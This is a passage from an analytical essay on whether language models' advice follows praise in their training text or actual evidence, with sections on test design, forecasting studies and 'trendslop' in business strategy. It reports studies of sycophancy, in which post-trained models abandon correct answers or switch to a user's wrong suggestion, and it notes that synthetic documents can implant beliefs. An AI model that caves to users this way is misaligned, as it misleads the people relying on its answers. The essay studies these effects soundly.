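Random variation aside, a positive α means that raters reward typical text beyond its quality. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. They then worked out what a standard form of preference training would do with such rewards if it reached its ideal result:

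new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Here β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. When two answers have equal quality, training changes their relative probabilities only through the exponent γ, which is above 1 whenever α is positive. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which is the squaring in the earlier example. In that case, if raters thought A and B equally good but preferred typical text, training would raise the share of A answers from 90% to 98.8%.

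The better-supported option, B, can still become the model's recommendation if raters reward it enough. Under the formula in *Verbalized Sampling*, B becomes more likely than A when its quality advantage divided by β exceeds γ × ln 9. If raters have no preference for typical text, γ is 1 and the threshold is about 2.2. If γ is 2, the threshold doubles to about 4.4. Raters who don't know the research will give B no advantage, however strong its evidence.

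It is an inference, though, that a preference for typical text extends to praised options. Zhang and colleagues measured how familiar whole answers were, and an answer can recommend an obscure method in very familiar prose. Equal correctness scores also mean only that the raters judged two answers equally correct.

A later study suggests that supervised fine-tuning, like preference training, also makes models' writing more typical. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) compared short stories written by two families of 7-billion-parameter models at successive stages of training. After post-training, the stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and 24% to 25% less surprising in the other, as measured by a base model from the opposite family. Nearly all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began.

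Nik Khah and Bahreini also used the models as judges, which matters because developers often use models in place of human raters. If post-trained judges strongly favoured predictable text, each round of training could add to the problem. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, post-training increased their preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point in every estimate. With only ten writing prompts, the study can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most, and its results for fiction may not apply to advice.

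Reward models, which predict human ratings during preference training, can still exaggerate other habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in these models to their training data and concludes that the standard procedure magnifies subtle quirks in that data. A slight preference among human raters can therefore become a stronger one in the model that learns from their ratings.

### Agreement and confidence after post-training

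Raters may also like answers that agree with them, and many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy. Others have found sycophancy in models that had no preference training. Yao and colleagues explain much of this disagreement by separating two behaviours. They used multiple-choice questions to test 13 saved versions of open models, ranging from base models to finished releases.

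Every base model already deferred to a claim placed before the question. Post-training mostly changed how strongly the models responded to different sources and largely preserved their ranking of those sources. Giving way in conversation had a different origin. When a user doubted a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models usually kept their answer. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly, depending on the model.

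This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training alone did not create it. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. Developers' choices evidently matter, and Yao and colleagues see no obvious reason why a model could not resist empty objections while still giving weight to credible sources.

Praise also influences advice through sycophancy. A manager who has read enthusiastic articles about A is more likely to suggest it, and a sycophantic model will then endorse A even if it would have recommended B to someone else. In the same experiments, when post-trained models had answered correctly and the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. When the suggestion came before the question, the range was 12% to 52%.

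Post-training also made the models much more confident. Yao and colleagues measured the difference between the log probabilities of each model's preferred answer and the runner-up. Post-training multiplied this difference by about 2 to 20, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 on the other. Squaring the probabilities, as in the simple example, doubles the difference, which is at the low end of the range they found.

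In these models, post-training usually strengthened whichever answer was already most likely. This is only indirect support for the premise that later training doesn't undo a dependence on praise, because the questions were factual and had fixed options. Developers could also reward models for weighing evidence well, and post-training would then strengthen an evidence-based answer once it had become the most likely one.

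### When model-written advice becomes training text

People publish text that models have written, and developers may train later models on it. If those models favour A more than human writers did, the next corpus will contain a larger share of passages recommending A. The example can be extended to show how far this might go. Suppose that each new model learns the proportions in its corpus, squares and rescales them, and writes part of the next corpus, while human writers continue to favour A 90% of the time:

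| Share of the new corpus written by models | A's share at the start | After one round | After two rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Half | 90% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| All | 90% | 98.8% | 99.98% | 100% |

The loop works this way only with sharpening, because a model that merely reproduced the proportions in its text would, on average, leave them unchanged. A steady supply of human writing also limits the drift, but only if the writers form their own views. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow GPT-4o's advice, and some of those people will presumably write about it.

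Research evidence could become rarer in the training text even if nobody contradicted it. If models wrote half the corpus and none of their passages cited systematic reviews, the share of passages citing them would fall from 5% to 2.5%. A prompt that evoked those passages would still produce B 80% of the time. But a model that needs a minimum share of such passages to learn from them, as the small models did with country comparisons, might no longer learn how they differ from the rest.

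*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that a related loop is possible. It analyses recommenders that shops and streaming services could use, which generate a user's next item from that person's earlier choices. Small differences in how often items appear in the data can grow into disproportionate differences in how often the system shows them. When users increasingly follow the suggestions and the platform retrains on the resulting records, recommendations can narrow over time, with little-known items disappearing first.

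These results hold for a simplified recommender that learns from clicks, views and purchases. Han and colleagues argue that the same biases are plausible in other systems that produce output step by step, including conversational agents, but they do not prove this for written advice. Text also differs from purchase records because a writer can explain why a popular option failed.

Researchers have observed parts of the loop separately, finding that post-trained models write more predictable stories and that people act on models' advice. Nobody appears to have followed an option's reputation from human writing into a model's recommendations, back into published text and on into a later model. Żatuchin repeated the brand questions after seven months and found almost the same pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.994 between the brands' shares in February and September. But Żatuchin requested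 the same model versions both times, so the result is little evidence of what retraining would do. To observe the whole loop, researchers would need a series of dated corpora in which they could identify the model-written passages, and a new model trained on each.

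## How to test whether a model follows praise or evidence

Suppose a researcher writes 100 questions, each asking a model to choose between two options for the same goal. In 70 of them, the more praised option also has better evidence. The other 30 are discordant pairs, in which the less praised option has better evidence. A model that always picks the more praised option would score 70% overall but get every discordant pair wrong. A model that picks the option with better evidence 70% of the time in both groups would get the same overall score.

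| Model | Correct on the 70 other pairs | Correct on the 30 discordant pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the praised option | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Picks the better-supported option 70% of the time | 49 | 21 | 70% |
| Picks at random | 35 | 15 | 50% |

The overall score also depends on how many discordant pairs the researcher includes. With 10 of them the first model would score 90%, and with 50 it would score 50%. A sound test therefore includes many discordant pairs and reports the results on them separately. If a model gets 15 out of 30 right, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. That result rules out a model that always follows praise, but not one that follows the evidence 60% of the time.

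A similar problem affects programs that predict the results of clinical trials. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, collected 9,996 comparisons between a treatment and an alternative from 7,207 trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Koyun had each program predict the difference in outcome twice, once with the treatment described and once with it hidden, and calculated:

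interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the treatment shown ÷ squared error with it hidden)

A conventional program trained on earlier trials had 21% less error than guessing the average effect for every treatment when it was shown the treatment, and 30% less when the treatment was hidden. Its interventional skill was therefore −0.12. It had learned how results usually look for a given disease and outcome. Claude Sonnet 5 had 57% less error than the average guess with the treatment shown and 46% less with it hidden, an interventional skill of 0.20. It did use the treatment, but most of its improvement over the average guess did not depend on knowing the treatment.

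Scoring can also mislead when an option has several names. Suppose a model gives the double count a probability of 50% and splits the other 50% evenly between "morning circle", "huddle" and "stand-up", three names for the same team talk. A researcher who compares the double count with "morning circle" alone would find a 75% preference for the double count, although the model has no preference between the two practices. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) measured this distortion in small models trained on mathematics problems with right and wrong answers. The right answer beat a single wrong one in 87% of comparisons, but had only 59% of the probability once Krestnikov counted every wrong answer the problem generator could produce.

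### A regression for the choice between two options

A score on discordant pairs treats them all alike, although the evidence may favour one option slightly or overwhelmingly. Logistic regression, which models the odds of a choice, can take account of the size of each difference:

ln(odds of choosing A) = b₁ × prevalence difference + b₂ × approval difference + b₃ × evidence difference + b₄ × order

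Each difference is A's value minus B's. If prevalence is the base-10 logarithm of the number of mentions, a difference of 1 means A has ten times as many mentions as B. Order is 1 when A comes first and −1 when B does. The researcher decides at random which option to call A, so the equation needs no constant.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Result that supports the thesis | Result that counts against it |
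|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | Pull of more mentions, other things equal | Clearly above zero | Close to zero |
| b₂ | Pull of more favourable mentions, other things equal | Clearly above zero | Close to zero |
| b₃ | Pull of better evidence, other things equal | Close to zero | Large enough to outweigh praise |
| b₄ | Pull of the first position | None | None |

Suppose the morning circle has ten times as many mentions as the double count, an approval 0.4 higher and an evidence rating two steps lower. With coefficients of 0.8 for mentions, 1.5 for approval, 0.5 for evidence and 0.3 for position, the sum is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.7 when the circle comes first, so the model chooses it 67% of the time. When the circle comes second, the model chooses it 52% of the time. If the evidence coefficient, b₃, were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the model would choose the circle only 21% of the time even in first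 position.

Both praise and evidence will probably influence the advice. If so, the ratio of their coefficients is more useful than either alone. Here b₁ ÷ b₃ is 1.6, so the evidence must be 1.6 steps better to offset a tenfold advantage in mentions. A result close to zero is only weak support for there being no effect unless its margin of error is narrow.

Discordant pairs matter in the regression too, because the effects of praise and evidence are hard to separate when the two nearly always agree. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of r between two measures multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1 ÷ (1 − r²), which is 1.3 at r = 0.5 and 5.3 at r = 0.9. The effect in logistic regression is similar.

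Answers to ten wordings of one question are not ten independent observations. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to study models' answers about revised medical guidelines, and grouped recommendations from the same guideline update when calculating standard errors. A test of advice should likewise group answers about the same pair of options, and preferably also group pairs that share an option.

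### Measuring praise and evidence

To measure prevalence properly, a researcher needs the model's training text, which is rarely available. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares eight models' views on US Supreme Court cases with those in public collections of text, but only the two OLMo models had trained on exactly the collection searched. For the others, the public text was a stand-in. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) also searches public text, counting product names in the 3.1 trillion tokens of the open Dolma corpus. If the stand-in differs much from the training text, b₁ will tend to be too small.

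The researcher could count only passages that mention both the practice and the goal, because the morning circle's reputation for raising morale is irrelevant to a question about packing errors. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a similar rule for facts. It counts a fact whenever both of the things the fact connects appear in one sentence, and allows for aliases and different capitalisation. *LMEnt* (2025) offers a more exact method on a smaller scale. Its corpus of 3.6 billion tokens comes with 400 million labelled mentions of 7.3 million people, places and other entities, and many of those mentions do not use the entity's name.

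Approval takes judgement as well as counting. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured something close to it for eight political issues. They sampled documents from open training collections, had a model label those that supported or opposed a policy, and calculated:

stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

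Unlike approval, this formula leaves out neutral documents. With 700 favourable, 100 unfavourable and 200 neutral mentions, the stance is 0.75 instead of 0.6. Stances in the training text correlated with the models' stances at 0.88 on average, but each correlation used only eight issues, and one of the three model families showed no significant correlation. Political opinions also have no counterpart to evidence support, so the result can't show whether models follow praise or evidence. It does show that researchers can measure approval in real training text and relate it to what models say.

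People don't always agree on whether a passage is favourable. When two annotators labelled 200 of the documents, their agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.89 depending on the issue, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of labelling model also matters. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a reanalysis of an education experiment in which eight models scored the pupils' essays. All eight sets of scores showed that the teaching had helped, but the estimated benefit varied substantially. A researcher measuring approval should therefore try several labelling models and check a sample by hand.

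The best starting point for rating the evidence is a systematic review that grades how certain the evidence is. Medicine has many such reviews, along with guidelines that turn them into recommendations. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that guidelines can go out of date between revisions, that recommended care varies by country, and that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from standard care. The researcher should therefore record the date, place and goal for each rating. Whoever rates the evidence shouldn't know how much praise the option has received, and should distinguish an option that nobody has tested from one that trials have found useless.

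### Controls on the question

Every pair should appear in both orders, so that a model that always picks the first option chooses each one half the time and doesn't appear to have a preference. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, made two extra versions of each multiple-choice question with the options rearranged. Reversed versions of a statement expose a model that agrees with whatever it reads. Ceron and colleagues put each political statement to the models in 72 ways, including negated and reversed versions, and sampled 30 answers to each.

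Names like "agile" and "empowerment" sound good before anyone has explained what they involve, so a test should also describe the practices in neutral words, such as "the team talks for ten minutes before each shift". If the model then recommends the practice less often, the name was contributing to the recommendation. If nothing changes, the model may have recognised the practice anyway. Koyun removed drug names from trial descriptions, yet a language model could still identify the hidden drug's class 45% of the time, compared with 2% by guessing. Hiding a name therefore gives only a lower bound on the name's effect. Koyun treats the interventional skill of 0.20 as a lower bound for the same reason.

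The facts of the case should also vary, so that the right answer changes. In one version, the warehouse's errors come from miscounting, which a double count would catch. In another, packers miss last-minute changes to orders, which a talk before the shift would fix. A model that recommends the circle both times is not basing its advice on the facts. Levina (2026) reports that models do this, choosing the same trendy strategies regardless of context. In a comparable check, Koyun swapped the treatment and the alternative, and Claude Sonnet 5's predicted effect changed sign in 86% of comparisons, as it should if the model was using the description.

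Forced choices are easy to score, but few people ask for advice that way. An open question, such as "How can I reduce packing errors?", lets the model suggest both practices, neither or something else. Prevalence may also influence the answer more, because the question doesn't mention the double count and the model has to generate that option itself. A test that uses only forced choices could miss this effect.

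Allowing a model to decline can also change its score. In the test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 37% of questions and GPT-4.1 never did. GPT-4o was less accurate than GPT-4.1 (45% versus 71%), but it picked outdated advice less than half as often. Researchers should report "I don't know" answers separately from wrong answers.

Finally, the researcher should ask the model in a separate conversation which option has better evidence. If it correctly names the double count but still recommends the circle, a mistake about the evidence isn't the reason. If it wrongly names the circle, it may have learned that mistake from the same praise. To help tell these cases apart, the researcher can rerun the regression with the model's evidence ratings in place of their own. If the praise coefficient falls to zero, this suggests that praise affects the recommendation by changing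 how the model rates the evidence. A coefficient that stays large suggests a direct effect.

Zeng and colleagues found that models can recognise a change in medical guidelines without fully incorporating it into their advice. They gave 14 models old recommendations together with the updated guidelines, covering 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers and fully incorporated it in 77.9%. The 20-point gap overstates the problem with the advice, because a minor omission could keep an answer from counting as fully incorporating the change, and 91.6% of the answers were clinically correct. They also tested the models with only the old recommendation and with no documents. Researchers could adapt this design to test whether models follow praise or evidence by giving them no documents, only enthusiastic articles, or those articles and a systematic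 review.

### How well models predict research results

A model can follow only evidence it has learned, so it helps to measure how well models predict what works. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used models to predict the outcomes of 276 economics experiments and reached 78% accuracy. The predictions were less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Because the experiments came from published work, the models may have memorized some of the results.

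*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) avoided most of this problem by using results released after the models' training data ended. Researchers often register a description of an experiment before they run it. Vivalt gave these descriptions to models without web access and asked them to forecast the effects. The sample contained 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result.

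| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Some of the remaining error is chance variation in the experiments. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and five of the six models' ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time. To check for leaks, Vivalt removed up to half the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, and every model still did better than the average of the other papers. However, Vivalt selected well-described experiments, which may be easier to forecast.

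The medical evidence is weaker. Koyun tested Llama 3.1 70B and could rule out exposure to the posted results for only 217 comparisons. The model's interventional skill on these was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.12. That interval is too wide to show whether the model's score of 0.08 on the full set came from memorized results.

Researchers have had mixed results when asking models to play the participants. Vivalt cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who used simulated responses to predict the effects of social science experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects but were systematically too large. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports worse results. GPT-4o and four open models, used without data from the trial, misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and the simulated effects of the interventions varied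 erratically in sign and size. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), which covers 11 climate-psychology interventions, models' estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, while regressions on the participants' demographics were off by about 4. Random assignment makes the groups' demographics similar, so such regressions should predict almost no effect. The models therefore apparently did worse than a guess that none of the interventions had any effect.

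These studies differ too much in their models and subjects to show whether asking for the effect directly works better than simulating people. For well-described economics experiments, lack of knowledge is now a less convincing explanation when a recent model recommends something that doesn't work. But neither Vivalt nor Koyun measured praise, and a model could forecast well on average while overestimating the treatments that the literature praises. Someone could test this with Vivalt's data by subtracting each result from its forecast and checking whether the overestimates are larger for treatments that received more praise.

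### Designs that come closer to showing cause

A regression can show that recommendations correlate with praise, but something else may cause both. Ceron and colleagues likewise note that their correlations do not establish that changing the training text would change the models' opinions.

Researchers can estimate the effect of praise by comparing models trained before and after a technique fell out of favor. They would pick a technique whose praise collapsed while the evidence about it stayed the same, and ask both models identical questions. Later models differ in other ways, so the researchers would also ask about techniques with steady reputations. Suppose the share of answers recommending the fallen technique drops from 60% to 30%, while the share for the steady ones drops from 60% to 55%. The best estimate of the effect of lost praise is then the difference between the two drops, or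 25 percentage points.

Suitable models exist for some periods. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduces ChronoGPT, whose versions are each trained only on text available by a given date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes yearly versions of ChronoGPT from 1999 to 2024, as well as TiMaGPT, a series of 12 small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which instruction-following versions of ChronoGPT were asked who won US presidential elections. The 1999 model named Bill Clinton for 1992 and none of the five later winners tested. This suggests that later information did not leak into its training data, but a model that knows very little would also pass. Small models may also give advice too poor to show whether they follow praise or evidence.

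Testing quality circles, whose popularity peaked in 1983, would require models with earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists historical models with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930, and another series in *Wieszcz-XIX* ends in 1946, so none of them covers the 1980s. Nobody appears to have run the comparison on any management fashion.

Guan and colleagues came closest to testing this, with a natural experiment in which the evidence had changed but the literature did not yet fully reflect it. They wrote 721 questions on which a current medical guideline disagreed with an older one. GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time, the outdated advice 15% of the time and either of two other wrong answers 3% of the time. All the models did worse on newer guidelines, and their accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping suddenly where their training data ended. Guan and colleagues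 suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text, but they did not count mentions. The outdated advice was also once supported by evidence, so the errors do not show that models follow praise.

The second design offers more control, because researchers write the training text themselves. They invent a practice, so that it has no earlier reputation, and set its praise and its trial results independently. With four versions of the text and four copies of a model, the results might look like this:

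| Praise in the training text | Recommended when trials find a benefit | Recommended when trials find none |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 70% |
| Low | 60% | 20% |

In these invented figures, praise adds 30 points when the trials are good and 50 when they are bad. Only the training text differs, so the researchers could attribute the differences to it. They would need to keep the total amount of text equal. To find out whether prevalence or approval mattered, they would also need to vary the two separately.

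Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, ran an experiment of this kind on facts. They trained Llama 2 7B on pairs of conflicting biographies of invented people, one in newspaper style and the other in novel style. The model favoured the newspaper version in 64% of test statements. They then added neutral biographies of some of the people, each agreeing with either the newspaper or the novel version, and tested the model on other people. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the neutral biographies supported both styles equally, and the model preferred novels when they supported novels nine times as often.

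The newspaper style, which signals reliability, lost its advantage when the rest of the text contradicted it. Systematic reviews might lose theirs in the same way in a field where most writing contradicts them. But a newspaper style is not evidence, and the model was recalling birthplaces and employers rather than giving advice.

Krestnikov trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. When the wrong answers followed one consistent rule, models of up to 86 million parameters assigned 47% to 49% of the probability to the right answer, after adjusting for length, so they did not favor it. A fashionable claim that many writers repeat in the same form is more like a consistent false rule than scattered mistakes, so models may not favor the evidence over it either. Larger models may do better, especially if they can tell which claims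 come from trials.

Nobody appears to have carried out the full design with recommendations, but the tools are available. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes how a model can write news articles, textbook passages and commentary that treat a chosen claim as true. The main experiments train once on each of 10,000 such documents per claim. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), training on such documents changed what Llama 3.3 70B believed, even though it rated many of them as highly artificial. Researchers could write similar collections about the morning circle, with glowing profiles in some and discouraging trial reports in others.

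### Disputed evidence, deserved praise and missing studies

The regression assumes that the researcher knows which option has better evidence, but experts often disagree. Errors in the evidence ratings can make a model look as if it follows praise when it doesn't, because praise that is correlated with the true evidence carries information missing from the ratings. Suppose a model follows only the true evidence, praise has a correlation of 0.5 with that evidence, and 30% of the variation in the researcher's ratings is noise. A linear version of the regression would then give praise a coefficient of about 0.18 and evidence about 0.64, although the true values are 0 and 1.

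Careful checking reduces this problem. In an audit of 100 comparisons from Koyun's first dataset, only 76 paired the right groups of patients. After Koyun changed the pairing rules, a new audit found 96. The faulty pairs had inflated Claude Sonnet 5's score. Its interventional skill fell from 0.39 to 0.27 after the repair, in the version of the test that included labels posted with the results. For advice, two people could rate each option independently, and the researcher could repeat the analysis using only the pairs on which the raters agree. However, this would exclude the less clear pairs, and people may need advice most where experts disagree.

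Well-supported options also attract more discussion, so some praise is deserved. A sensible adviser would give praise some weight, particularly when nobody has run a good trial, and a positive praise coefficient is not a fault in that case. But a sensible adviser would give praise less weight as the evidence becomes more certain. The researcher can test for this by adding a term that multiplies the praise difference by the certainty of the evidence, which would have a negative coefficient for a sensible adviser. If praise has as much weight when several large trials contradict it as when there are no trials, the model is following praise at the expense of evidence.

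The hardest problem may be *publication bias*, the tendency for studies with favourable results to be published more often. Suppose a useless practice is tested in many small trials, each with a standard error of 0.2. The estimates scatter around zero, but if journals publish only those above zero, the average published effect is 0.2 × √(2/π), or about 0.16. A fashionable practice probably attracts many small studies, so its evidence rating is likely to be too high. Some pairs that are really discordant will then seem to agree, and a model that follows praise will seem to follow evidence.

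Models learn from the same incomplete record. Vivalt found few negative effects in either the reported results or the forecasts, and could measure the forecasts' accuracy only for outcomes that the papers reported. Vivalt extracted 14,103 questions from the registered descriptions but could match only 5,307 to a published number. Many of the rest may have failed to match for innocent reasons, such as a change in how a paper defined an outcome.

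Registration helps because it creates a record of studies that never reach a journal. However, Koyun notes that results are not always posted on ClinicalTrials.gov and that posting depends on the sponsor. Someone reviewing a management technique may have no registry to search. A researcher can still rate the evidence twice, once with all the studies and once with only the large or registered ones, and see which pairs become discordant or stop being so.

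## Business and career advice

Asked to choose between two strategies for a company, most language models pick the same one, almost whatever the company does. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, call this pattern "trendslop". Their article, in *Harvard Business Review*, covers seven choices:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
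|---|---|---|
| Exploration or exploitation | Put money into new markets and breakthroughs | Get more from the existing business |
| Centralisation or decentralisation | Decide at headquarters | Let local units decide |
| Short term or long term | Secure this quarter's earnings | Invest over several years |
| Competition or collaboration | Take market share from rivals | Work with other firms to enlarge the market |
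| Radical or incremental innovation | Attempt risky changes that could redefine the industry | Make continuous small improvements |
| Differentiation or commoditisation | Offer something unique at a higher price | Sell a standard product at the market price and keep costs low |
| Automation or augmentation | Replace workers with technology | Use technology to extend what workers can do |

The researchers put each choice 50 times to seven systems: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and GPT-5, the last through OpenAI's API. The systems overwhelmingly recommended differentiation, consistently preferred augmentation and nearly always favoured the long term. They disagreed substantially only on exploration versus exploitation, where ChatGPT strongly favoured exploration.

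If a system picks one option in 90% of 50 answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so chance can't explain a preference that strong. But 50 runs of one question show only how consistently a system answers that question. ChatGPT and GPT-5 come from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general pattern than agreement between, say, Claude and DeepSeek.

### Changing the prompt and the company

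Romasanta and colleagues then ran more than 15,000 trials on GPT-5 with altered prompts. They reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. In another 15,000 or more trials, they varied the company, which could be a multinational, a technology startup, a bank, a healthcare provider or a nonprofit. They also varied its description, from a bare mention of the industry to a detailed account.

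| What changed | Reported effect on the share of answers giving the usual preference |
|---|---|
| Any change of prompt, for differentiation and augmentation | Fell by less than 2% |
| Changes of prompt, for the other five choices | Generally moved by 22%, sometimes up and sometimes down |
| Reversing the order of the options | Fell by 19% |
| Adding context about the company | Moved by 11% on average, sometimes up and sometimes down |

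The article doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, which matters when a preference is mild. If a model picks collaboration 60% of the time, a 19% fall leaves 41% if it is in percentage points and about 49% if it is relative.

Fashion probably doesn't explain all seven preferences, because the order of the options affects the models' choices, and collaboration has the same reputation whether a question mentions it first or second. Romasanta and colleagues concede that this effect is no sign of better reasoning, and suggest that the direction of the bias may be partly random. A model that chose collaboration 80% of the time in one order and 61% in the other would still choose it about 70% of the time overall. The preferences for differentiation and augmentation hardly changed under any prompt, so they are the most likely to reflect a real influence of praise.

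The effect of context is harder to interpret because the article does not establish which option was right for which company. If a bank and a startup need different strategies, an average change of 11% seems small. But if the long term was the better choice in every case, a good adviser's answers would not have changed at all. Some of the changes strengthened the usual preference and others weakened it, as they should if the cases really called for different answers. A better test would use cases with an agreed answer, such as a firm that will run out of cash in six weeks, and check whether the model switches to the short term.

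Choi's *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making* found a larger response to the facts. Choi based six cases on the history of the carmaker Tesla, sometimes without naming the company. In the first case, electric cars have less than 0.02% of the market and batteries cost about $1,000 per kilowatt-hour. A new firm can start with hybrids and fuel cells, build a fast electric sports car or develop a shared platform with a large carmaker.

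Across the cases, models chose "technology leadership", the sports car in this example, about 60% of the time. That rose to 70% when the case stressed opportunities and fell to 49% when it included unfavourable facts, as more models chose to follow quickly or work with others. The 49% is doubtful, because a separate breakdown in the same paper implies a fall of only about 4 points. Changing the numbers in a case by up to 20% made almost no difference, though a change of that size might not alter the right answer either. Tesla itself chose technology leadership, with great success, so a model that recognised the story could recommend it without favouring technology in general.

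### Does praise explain the preferences?

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' preferences to their training text. They argue that posts about finding a unique value proposition far outnumber accounts of firms that succeeded through efficient supply chains. They also argue that words such as "collaboration" and "augmentation" have pleasant associations, while "centralisation" and "automation" sound oppressive. Both explanations are plausible, but the article reports no counts of how often the training text mentions these ideas or how often it approves of them.

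Other writers have repeated the explanation without testing it. In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) argues from how models work and from benchmark results that they are sensitive to how often something occurs in their training data. In the *Fortune* article *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, Rogelberg (2026) presents it as settled that a model repeats key phrases according to how often they appeared in its training data. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* adds a theory of why models converge on buzzwords. No replication or full paper with the prompts and data seems to have appeared, and the systems tested have since had several successors.

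The wording of the options offers a simpler explanation for the preference against commoditisation, one of the two firmest. In ordinary business English, commoditisation means that a firm's product becomes interchangeable with its rivals' products, so customers buy whichever is cheapest and margins shrink. The article uses the word for cost leadership, the strategy of producing more cheaply than anyone else, and describes it as accepting "price-taker status". A cost leader may sell at the market price, but it profits because its costs are lower than its rivals'. A firm without that advantage would earn very little. A model that advises against commoditisation may therefore be correctly applying the word's ordinary meaning. Repeating the trials with "become the lowest-cost producer" would show how much of the preference depends on the wording.

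The preference for augmentation could come from later training. Developers reward models for avoiding harm, and a recommendation to replace workers might look harmful to the people rating answers. The model would then favour augmentation even if the business press had praised both options equally. If models that have had only pretraining also prefer augmentation, later training can't be the whole cause.

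Romasanta and colleagues also object that the models' advice contradicts established theory, since Michael Porter, a leading writer on strategy, treats cost leadership as a viable and often superior position, and they point to Walmart and Costco. But Porter's theory is itself among the most praised in management, and two successful retailers cannot show how the strategy works out for most firms that try it. The article compares the models' choices with theory rather than with evidence, so it cannot show that any of the seven choices was a discordant pair.

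### The case against doing both

When ChatGPT did not have to choose, it often recommended both options, such as differentiation and low cost. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap" and advise managers to treat a hybrid recommendation as a warning sign, citing Porter's claim that a firm pursuing both strategies ends up "stuck in the middle".

The claim is based on the idea that the two strategies need different organisations. Low costs come from standard products, long production runs and tight budgets, while differentiation requires variety, design and marketing. For example, a cost leader might make an item for $6 and sell it for $10, while a specialist makes a better one for $10 and sells it for $14. Each earns $4 per item. A firm that attempts both strategies might spend $9 on an item that customers will pay $11 for, and earn only $2.

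Critics reply that differentiation can reduce costs. A factory with fixed costs of $300,000 that sells 100,000 items must recover $3 on each. If a better design raises sales to 150,000, the figure falls to $2. Even if the design adds 80 cents to the cost of each item, the firm has a better product that costs 20 cents less per item. Whether this happens depends on how much sales grow and how large the fixed costs are, so it will vary by industry. Researchers have compared the results of pure and hybrid strategies since the 1980s, and their findings conflict.

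A hybrid recommendation is therefore reasonable to question but not in itself a mistake. The warning is weaker still for some of the other choices. Management researchers call the combination of exploration and exploitation "ambidexterity", and Romasanta and colleagues mention it as a possible reason why models disagreed on that choice. They nevertheless give combining radical and incremental innovation as an example of the trap. A better objection to ChatGPT's hybrids is that they may come from a tendency to give balanced answers, like the even-handed lists of brands that Żatuchin found. If so, the model would recommend both strategies whether or not a firm could manage the combination.

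### Models that run a company

Simulating a company makes it possible to score strategic decisions, whereas advice alone has no score. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models run Back Bay Battery, a simulated battery maker that business schools use for teaching. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of the company's revenue and a new type about 20%. Each year for eight simulated years, the model sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two types.

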